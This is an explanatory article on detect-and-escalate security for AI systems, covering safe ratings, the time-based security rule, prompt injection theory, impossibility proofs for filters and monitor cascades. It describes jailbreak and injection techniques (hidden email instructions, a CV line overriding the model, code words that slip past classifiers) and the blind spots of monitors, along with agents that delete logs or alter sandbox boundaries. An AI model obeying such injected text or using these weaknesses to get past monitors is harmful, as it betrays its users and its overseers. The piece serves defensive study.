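# Detect-and-escalate security for AI systems that cannot be made invulnerable

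## What does it mean to detect and escalate rather than prevent?

A detect-and-escalate defence is designed on the assumption that some attacks will get past its barriers. It relies on noticing those attacks and responding with stronger checks or measures. Banks, nuclear sites and computer networks have worked this way for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted this approach for chatbots and similar systems because nobody can guarantee that such a system will resist every attack. Pure prevention would need a barrier that no attacker ever crosses, and even the people who build and test burglary safes do not treat a safe as one.

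Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, points out that every safe will open eventually, and that safes differ in how long this takes, what resources it needs and what evidence it leaves. Testing laboratories rate safes by how long they withstand a particular kind of attack. For the TL-15 rating of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing organisation, two skilled testers attack the door with tools and try to make a hole of at least six square inches. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the safe passes if it holds out for 15 minutes, counting only the time the tools are in use. Safes in higher classes must last longer or withstand more destructive attacks. A UL bulletin (2009) lists some classes that must withstand cutting torches or explosives, and some in which the whole body must hold as well as the door.

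The best UL categories in Blaze's survey are 15, 30 and 60 minutes. A burglar on site would probably need longer, because the tests give the attacker good equipment and a laboratory to work in. But a tool that wasn't available when the safe was tested could shorten the time considerably, and Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines for comparison that don't guarantee a minimum or maximum time.

A safe rated to resist a break-in for sixty minutes gives little protection in an empty building over a long weekend, because the delay only helps if an alarm brings someone before the time runs out. Some US regulations pair the safe with an alarm. The 2002 edition of the drug-storage rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21 CFR 1301.72*, required a safe that resists forced entry for ten man-minutes (one person working for ten minutes) and, where the quantity and type of drugs made it necessary,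 an alarm wired to a security company, the police or a staffed control station. The current rule on classified papers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage*, requires agencies that keep Top Secret material in an approved container to add another safeguard, such as an alarm with responders who arrive within 15 minutes. If the papers are in an open storage area without other layers of security around it, the responders must arrive within five minutes.

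### The time rule

The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, made a general rule out of this. Let P be the time for which the barrier resists, D the time until somebody detects the attack, and R the time the response takes after that. The defence works if

P > D + R

Suppose a vault can resist burglars for 30 minutes, and guards arrive 15 minutes after the alarm. If the alarm sounds at minute 5, the guards arrive at minute 20, while the burglars are still cutting. If it sounds at minute 20, they arrive at minute 35, five minutes after the door has given way. The alarm has to sound before minute 15, because only the time the door holds after the alarm helps the guards arrive before the burglars get in.

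Under the rule, a container that takes ten minutes longer to open gives the same margin as guards who arrive ten minutes sooner, which makes the rule useful for deciding what to buy. It also reveals problems in arrangements that look sound. Blaze reports that US government containers are rated to resist forced attack for either zero or ten minutes, so even the better rating is too short if guards take 15 minutes to respond. The arrangement still works because the ratings are so pessimistic (Blaze thinks that opening even a zero-minute container may take an hour or longer in the field) and because an alarm can go off when the intruder enters the room, well before anyone touches the container.

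Schwartau also considered barriers that give almost no protection. A jeweller's window breaks at one blow, so P is zero. The alarm takes a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, which gives the thieves 121 seconds inside. Schwartau calls this the exposure time, E = D + R, and the owner has to work out how much a thief could take in that time. He recommended treating computer networks the same way, because nobody could say how long a firewall would hold. In his example, a network detects an intrusion in 10 seconds, but telling the person on duty takes two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes five, and the repair takes another two. The intruder has access for 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and all but 10 seconds of that is response time.

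Setting P to zero is reasonable when nobody knows its real value. Blaze ends on the same gap, noting that designers can use tests of safes to work out how fast an alarm response has to be, but that information security had no comparable measurements. The rule is still taught despite this gap. Peer to Peer (2025), a magazine for people who run technology in law firms, explains it with the example of a bank alarm that takes two minutes to reach police who are five minutes away.

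### From guarded sites to computer networks

Schwartau's rule assumes detection happens at a known moment, but sensors miss things and guards can lose a fight. The people who protect nuclear sites had already included both possibilities in their calculations. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, written for two late-1970s pocket calculators, describes EASI, a method for estimating the chance of interrupting an intruder from figures for detection, communication, delay and response.

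John Matter's course material for Sandia National Laboratories, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), gives the standard formula for the effectiveness of a defence along one path into a site. The formula multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation. Interruption means that enough guards arrive before the intruders finish to make them stop and deal with the guards. Neutralisation means that the guards then defeat the intruders.

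The probability of interruption depends only on sensors that can raise an alarm while the guards still have time to arrive. The critical detection point is the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm leaves them enough time. Suppose the guards need five minutes to arrive. An outer fence has a 50% chance of detecting an intruder with twelve minutes of work left, an inner door has a 60% chance with eight minutes left, and a vault sensor has a 99% chance with three minutes left. The door is the critical detection point, so the vault sensor doesn't count despite its higher detection rate. If the fence and the door miss independently, the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. If the guards win nine such encounters in ten, the defence works 72% of the time.

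For this arithmetic, both probabilities have to describe the same attack. The Sandia course lets students combine figures from separate models to save time, although its slides call this shortcut "now-discredited". A site also has many paths, and a sensible intruder picks the worst defended, so the course rates the whole site by that path.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection for computer security. She started from the premise that most working systems had security flaws, that finding and fixing all of them was not feasible, and that authorised users could abuse even a system without flaws. She proposed keeping a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves and reporting departures from it. A burst of failed passwords, for example, might be someone trying to break in. Detecting an intruder this way did not depend on knowing how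 they got in.

By the end of 2010, the same thinking had reached senior officials in American government security. Fox News reported a speech by Debora Plunkett, who headed the part of the National Security Agency (NSA) that protects national security information. She said there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more" and that the agency had to build its systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in. In *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, Rash (2010) replied that proper security had always assumed breaches. By 2014 Microsoft had a strategy called "Assume Breach", in which a red team (people employed to attack a system in order to test it) simulated real break-ins to its cloud services. Microsoft (2016) then suggested that customers consider putting more of their resources into detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets,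 rather than into keeping attackers out. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* now go further and treat a breach as inevitable or as something that has probably happened already. This approach requires constant monitoring and access rules narrow enough that one break-in does not give an attacker access to everything.

### The same idea applied to AI

The barrier in a chatbot is mostly training, in which developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Attackers try to get round this with jailbreaks, which are requests worded or arranged so that the model gives help it should refuse. The user might tell the model to play a character who has no rules, or hide the forbidden question in a maths word problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe both tricks in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and doubt that training can ever make a model totally robust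 to them. The paper is Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of tasks.

In a prompt injection, hostile instructions sit in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. The user may be innocent. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The harm depends on what the assistant can do. A plain chatbot would at worst write something odd or misleading, but an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages, might forward the inbox.

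A monitor is a program, model or person that examines requests, outputs or actions for signs of attack and flags anything suspicious. Escalation means passing the flagged case to a stronger check, or applying a stronger measure such as blocking the answer. Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, so flagging 180 of 200 attacks gives a recall of 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so flagging 100 of 10,000 ordinary requests gives a rate of 1%. A developer can usually raise recall by setting the monitor to flag more cases, but this also stops more people who meant no harm. Shah and colleagues describe this trade-off, and add that monitoring can slow the service down or cost too much to run.

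Cost is the reason for using more than one monitor. The DeepMind plan proposes what it calls hierarchical supervision: a cheap system looks at all of a model's outputs and escalates the most suspicious or unclear ones to more capable and more expensive monitors. "Unclear" is doing real work there. A cheap monitor that knows when it is unsure can send up the puzzling cases along with the plainly bad ones, and for this reason the plan treats research on uncertainty as part of monitoring. (How the cheap monitor sets its threshold is a subject of its own.)

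Shah and colleagues make this proposal mainly to defend against a misaligned model, one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, which they compare to an untrusted insider in a company. For misuse by outsiders, they describe a similar arrangement, which they credit to Anthropic in 2024. Small models check every user's request and pass a small proportion of uncertain ones to a larger model. Human reviewers can also serve as monitors. They are much slower than software but may be harder to fool with a trick that works on language models in general. The plan is a research agenda that proposes hierarchical supervision as a design to build and gives no test results.

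*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers markets where many AI agents deal with one another, also combines prevention with real-time detection and response. It argues that preventive measures alone cannot cover new kinds of group behaviour or unexpected collusion.

How well the time rule carries over depends on whether the system must wait for the monitor's check before it acts. *Safety Cases* (2024) separates two ways of handling a dangerous output. Runtime filtering blocks an action before the system executes it. Catch-and-contain lets the system act and shuts it down once a monitor has identified something bad. With filtering, the user waits while the check runs, and an attack that the filter misses gets through. With catch-and-contain, the developer is in the same position as the vault owner and has to respond before the damage is done.

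Some harms can't be undone once they are detected. After a user has read dangerous information, nobody can take it back the way guards can recover stolen jewels. To be useful, a warning has to come earlier, while the attacker is still looking for a jailbreak that works or still needs many more answers to finish a long project.

The quantities in the rule are also hard to fill in for AI, and R is often missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a DeepMind model could not cause severe harm by covertly working against its developer. One of its objections is that the argument relies on human oversight without defining how quickly anyone would intervene or how a concern would be escalated. Without those details, nobody can check whether the response would come in time.

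P, the time a barrier holds off an attacker, is worse because it can collapse. Drilling one safe does not make the next one easier to drill. In computing, as Blaze noted, a cheap and low-risk attack can bring a benefit that others easily replicate, and a jailbreak is about as easy to copy as an attack can be. A barrier that took its first attacker weeks to break may stop the next one only for as long as it takes to paste some text. Schwartau's cautious assumption that P = 0 is then nearly accurate, and the developer has to think about exposure.

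### Three different aims

An AI defence can be designed to make attacks fail, to make them require more resources, or to limit the harm when they succeed. A measure that does badly at one of these may do well at another, but people often call a defence "effective" without saying which they mean.

Refusal training and filters that block an answer before the user sees it are meant to make attacks fail. The natural measure of their success is the share of attempts that fail, but this is little help in predicting whether they will stop an attacker who can try a thousand times without consequence.

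A safe's rating describes how hard it is to break into. If a jailbreak takes an expert forty hours to find, the barrier has failed to prevent the attack, but it may still have stopped nearly everyone who lacked the skill or patience. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of partial gain when they discuss removing dangerous abilities from a model. They argue that making an ability harder to restore reduces risk even if the removal is incomplete, particularly when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Detection can also make attacks harder, because an attacker who loses an account with every flagged attempt has to keep finding new ones.

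Limiting harm means planning for attacks that succeed. Even if an email agent that can read messages but not send them obeys a planted instruction, it cannot email the inbox's contents to an attacker. Some measures are outside the AI system. The DeepMind plan, for example, includes using AI to quickly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that someone who gets help with a cyberattack has fewer of them to exploit. A test that counted only how often the model refused would not measure these protections.

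## Why can AI systems not be guaranteed secure?

Doubts that an AI system can be guaranteed secure rest on three separate grounds: the way language models process text, mathematical proofs about filters, and the record of defences that attackers have beaten. These grounds vary in strength. The first mostly concerns prompt injection. The proofs also cover jailbreaks, but they depend heavily on their assumptions and give a developer little idea of how hard an attack would be in practice.

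### Instructions and data in one stream

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that developers may never stop prompt injection as completely as they stopped SQL injection, an older attack on websites. The NCSC published the analysis, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

The older attack exploits SQL, a language that programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types a command after their surname in a form, the database may run that command too, and the visitor may be able to copy or change everything in the database. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then handles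 the text as a surname, whatever it contains. By David C's account, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, but a language model has no equivalent of the gap. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both earlier tokens in that sequence. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to favour real instructions, or scan for injection attempts, but David C objects that all these methods try to add a distinction between instructions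 and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

Measurements inside models support this. Chat models receive text inside tags that mark its source, such as the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) put ordinary web text inside different tags and used it to build probes, which estimate from a model's internal state which source the model attributes a passage to. When a passage's tag and style pointed to different speakers, style dominated. The model represented injected text as coming from the speaker the text imitated, and gave it that speaker's authority.

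Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the argument into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "should" gets the same numbers in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. Suppose someone looks at a piece of the model's internal state and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Even the best possible method of guessing is wrong with probability

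P = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of state. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap, which is the only case that allows perfect separation. At a TV of 0.98, the best guess is wrong 1% of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. The result depends on that assumption, and the overlap could be very small.

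A small overlap is not very reassuring, because attackers choose their text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can use an optimiser, a program that automatically searches for inputs that break the separation. A model that mistakes data for instructions in one out of a hundred ordinary documents might do so far more often in documents an attacker has tuned.

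David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and four other agencies co-wrote, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. These actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection. Developers can fix this weakness in a conventional program. David C adds "inherently" because a language model's weakness comes from how it processes text, so developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

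None of this explains jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. It also applies only to current model designs. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or in which a program outside the model decides which tools it may use. They compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. Researchers identified that flaw in the 1970s, and the industry needed about three decades of layered defences to contain it. Languages such as Rust and Java eventually removed it from programs written in them. Something similar could happen with language models, and David C says only that complete mitigation "may never" come.

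Cleanly separating instructions from data would still leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can distort what an agent does even when the agent follows no outside instructions, for instance through the values it passes to a tool. An agent that pays invoices could ignore every command hidden in an invoice and still send the money to a fraudster's account number printed on it.

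### The argument from Gödel

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can enforce a policy on every prompt. Guardrails here are filters, rules and any other checks that keep a model within its operator's policy. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs, and applies it to an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. The system's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding a harmless preface to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt. A checker is an algorithm that accepts a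 statement only when it can verify a proof of that statement.

For any large number n, the statement "every program that outputs this forbidden prompt is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. If the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, someone could write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, shortest first, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program has to contain n, which takes only about 20 bits if n is a million. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

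Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. It shows that a checker can't prove a certain true statement about how short a program can produce a forbidden prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without proving that statement. For example, a filter that blocks everything lets no harmful prompt through, even though its checker can't prove the statement either.

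Vassilev offers an informal argument that is more persuasive than the theorem. Language is ambiguous, and a request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A finite set of rules has to deal with endless ways of phrasing and framing such a request. Real models accept only a limited length of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second proof for that case, but the more practical obstacle is that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt.

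### Filters weaker than the model

A second mathematical argument is closer to what developers actually build. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The group includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They assume that

- the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings;
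- the filter must accept harmless prompts with high probability, and there are many different harmless prompts;
- time-lock puzzles exist.

Under these assumptions, they prove that for some models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. The classic version relies on repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, squaring 2 ten times, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of the work. The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat in a cycle whose length divides (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 4 more than a multiple of 60, so the remainder is the same as for 2⁴,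 which is 16. With enormous primes, the puzzle's maker can still use this shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squaring.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose their words. The attacker replaces these numbers with the puzzle, which looks random, so the resulting text reads like an ordinary harmless prompt. The model in the proof recovers the numbers, opens the puzzle and carries out the request, while the filter doesn't have enough time even to detect the puzzle.

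An ordinary chatbot would simply answer the harmless-looking prompt, unlike the model Ball and colleagues construct, which they concede may be contrived. They reply that cryptographers have seen contrived flaws turn into real ones, such as the flaw behind a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outsider's filter has to work for any model, whatever its internals, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out.

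The theorem refutes any claim that a filter is guaranteed to protect every model, but it tells a developer much less about one particular model. It establishes only that the guarantee fails for some models, so the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem does.

The assumption about speed is realistic, since a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. Ball and colleagues note that Meta's filtering model, Llama Guard 4, has about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading chatbots. The gap also matters for detect-and-escalate designs. If a small monitor can't distinguish a hidden attack from a harmless prompt, it can't selectively escalate the attack, and a stronger monitor behind it will see the attack only by chance.

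Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that check the model's answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that neither the model nor the filter can directly measure the harm in an answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to give up on filters for plainly dangerous answers.

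### What the proofs leave open

A system that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so a sensible theorem has to exclude it. Ball and colleagues do this by requiring the filter to accept harmless prompts. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) base their proof on the conflict between safety and usefulness. They show that a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them can't do all three of these things: leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every prompt safe. They verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

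Suppose each prompt has a harm score and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The program must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those scoring 0.49 or 0.4999. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, some prompt scoring exactly 0.5 must also come through unchanged, even though it doesn't count as safe. The program could avoid this by turning every prompt into the same harmless one, but it would no longer be useful. A filter that can reject prompts also avoids the problem, because rejection is a sudden jump and not a gradual rewrite. Bhatt and colleagues list such filters, output checks and human review among the defences their theorem doesn't cover.

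The proof also shows that a bad prompt existing is different from an attacker finding it. As with a safe, security in practice depends on how long the attacker needs. Vassilev also concedes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, which leaves defenders room to harden their systems. Ball and colleagues do give a method, but it works on the model in their proof. Experiments are needed to measure how hard the search is for a real product, and a later section covers how to do this.

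### The record so far

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their methods in response, beat most of the published defences tested.

This is evidence about difficulty, which the proofs don't provide. It covers only particular defences, and a future one may do better. A success by expert researchers also doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could have done the same. But a developer who promises that a new defence will hold now has to explain how it differs from the many that failed.

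OpenAI reached a similar view from work on its own browser, Atlas, which includes an agent that can click and type for the user. The company trained a model to attack the agent, and the model found strategies that had not turned up in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks. Although the company has a commercial interest in the browser seeming secure, its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

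### What ordinary code can guarantee

Some properties of an AI system don't depend on the model. For example, a read-only email agent can't send anything (the section on agents explains such designs). Pant and colleagues leave these designs outside their theorem for this reason, and David C recommends putting more effort into them than into keeping hostile text away from the model.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, defend guarantees more broadly. They infer from Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs, that no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. But they argue that a developer could instead build a model from operations already proved to meet the standard. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts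 even the impossibility claim, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether such questions are decidable.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but that the check may take an impractical amount of computation. The result would also not reliably apply to the system after it had modified itself. Today's language models get their abilities from training on huge amounts of text rather than from being assembled out of proven parts, so for now the guarantees have to come from the software around the model.

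Limits enforced in code are narrow, and they work only if they forbid the right actions and the agent cannot change them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write to any file. When someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports similar problems from a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attacker needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

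Ordinary code also does little to prevent misuse of a chatbot. A program can check that no email is sent outside an organization, but no simple rule determines whether an explanation of chemistry is dangerous. Models or people have to judge that, and both make mistakes.

### Designing for the risk that remains

David C advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of prompt injection, and treating the rest as residual risk, which remains even when all the safeguards work as intended. Marking outside text as data makes an attack less likely to succeed. A list of banned phrases works poorly because attackers can reword a phrase endlessly. David C also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A model reading a stranger's email should have only the privileges the stranger would get, which limits the impact of an attack.

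David C suggests that a system whose security can't tolerate the residual risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. An assistant that drafts replies for someone to approve could meet that standard, but one that moves money based on incoming email would struggle to.

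Despite his theorem, Vassilev thinks constant work on guardrails is worthwhile, because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST (2026), the institute's announcement of the paper, he describes the aim as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and calls the result "partial security". Security in this sense needs continual upkeep and depends on the resources of the particular attacker.

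Monitoring can also make attacks harder. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get an injection right, and advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and its tool use. A run of failed tool calls may then reveal an attack before it succeeds, leaving time to respond. An attacker who copies a working injection may cause no failures, so the monitor also has to examine successful actions.

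## How does a cheap monitor decide what an expensive one should check?

A cascade is a chain of monitors like the one in DeepMind's plan. In the simplest kind, the cheap monitor scores how suspicious each case looks, and the expensive one checks only cases that score above a threshold. Anthropic's work on its Constitutional Classifiers is a well-documented example, because the company had people attack four successive versions and published both the results and the costs.

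A classifier here is a monitor trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic trained the first generation on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. One classifier checked the prompts and another checked the answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

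Further testing found attacks that worked because the two classifiers read prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer did not flag it. Such attacks also make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of expert-level science questions from 74% to 32%, but another reduced it only to 49%, so an attacker who keeps looking may find one that weakens the model less.

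Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade, but it used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced because a larger model now had to read every answer. The cascade was a way to reduce that compute.

### Escalating instead of refusing

A monitor that works alone needs a high threshold, because every false positive is a refusal that annoys a real user. In a cascade, a false positive from the cheap monitor only triggers a second check, which Anthropic compares to passing a case to a manager. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges and the cheap monitor flags 10% of them. Refusing every flagged exchange would mean 100,000 refusals, but sending them to an expensive monitor that blocks one in 200 would mean only 500. The developer can therefore set the cheap monitor's threshold low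 enough to catch nearly every attack, even if the monitor is not very good at telling attacks from harmless requests.

In the two-stage version, the expensive monitor was a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The cheap monitor was an internal model about a third its size. Cunningham and colleagues set the cheap monitor's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. They set the expensive monitor's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. With these thresholds, the cheap monitor sent about 10% of traffic to the expensive one.

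### What a cascade costs

Every case pays for the first check, and only the escalated cases pay for the second:

cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and e the share of cases escalated. If c₂ is 1, c₁ is a third of that, and 10% of cases are escalated, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, or 43% of the cost of running the expensive monitor on everything. The cheap monitor accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

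Halving the price of the cheap check would save a further 0.167, compared with 0.05 from halving the escalated share.

The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less to run than the exchange classifier, although the cascade deserves only part of the credit. A newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier gave a threefold reduction by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. (The formula gives 2.3, but its inputs are rounded.)

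Escalating more prompts saves less compute. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small monitor of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. The large monitor received 43% of prompts in one setting and 62% in another that had better results. If compute is proportional to model size, the second setting uses about 64% as much as running the large monitor on every prompt.

A cascade can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models. Cases can pass from activation probes (explained below) to a model that reviews them, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. Each stage runs only on the cases that reach it, so the later stages can use checks that would be far too expensive to run on every conversation.

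### What a cascade misses

Escalating only what the cheap monitor flags lowers recall. If the expensive monitor makes the final decision, the system blocks an attack only when both monitors flag it. Suppose each catches 95% of attacks and their errors are independent. The system then blocks 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, the cheap monitor misses 50 and the expensive one misses another 47 or 48, so nearly twice as many get through as if the expensive monitor had checked everything.

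False positive rates multiply in the same way, so a second stage reduces false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools that test computer systems for weaknesses, gives an example in which 5% of cases are real. The first stage has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the second has 85% and 10%. The share of flagged cases that are real rises from 14% after the first stage to 57% after the second, while recall falls from 90% to 76.5% (0.9 × 0.85).

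The review warns that errors are often not independent, because two monitors from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. Shared false positives defeat the purpose of the cascade, since the second monitor repeats the false alarms it should be clearing. Shared misses do less harm. If both monitors miss the same 5% of attacks, the cascade still catches 95%. But however the errors overlap, the cascade can't catch more attacks than its weaker stage. This is another reason to set the first threshold low. With 99% recall at the first stage and 95% at the second, the pair catches about 94% of attacks.

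A cascade can also perform worse than one of its monitors alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested combinations of two monitors on requests containing an image and text. When the second monitor had to confirm the first one's flags, false positives fell to between 0% and 1.1%, but recall fell below that of the first monitor alone. When the second monitor instead checked whatever the first had *not* flagged, the cascade escalated more than 90% of traffic and still did worse than the stronger monitor alone.

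### Reading the model's own activations

With 77% of the cost in the cheap stage, Cunningham and colleagues looked for something cheaper than a separate model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers as it processes a token. It normally uses them once and discards them. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

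score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the text resembles the harmful examples in the training data. The sum takes very little computing because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being guarded.

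A probe gives a score at every token, and some of those scores are flukes, so Anthropic averages them, over 16 tokens at a time during training. Suppose fifteen tokens score −3 and one, perhaps the word "toxin" in a biology question, scores 10. The average is about −2.2, which is below a threshold of 0 and doesn't trigger a flag. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 would trigger one. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

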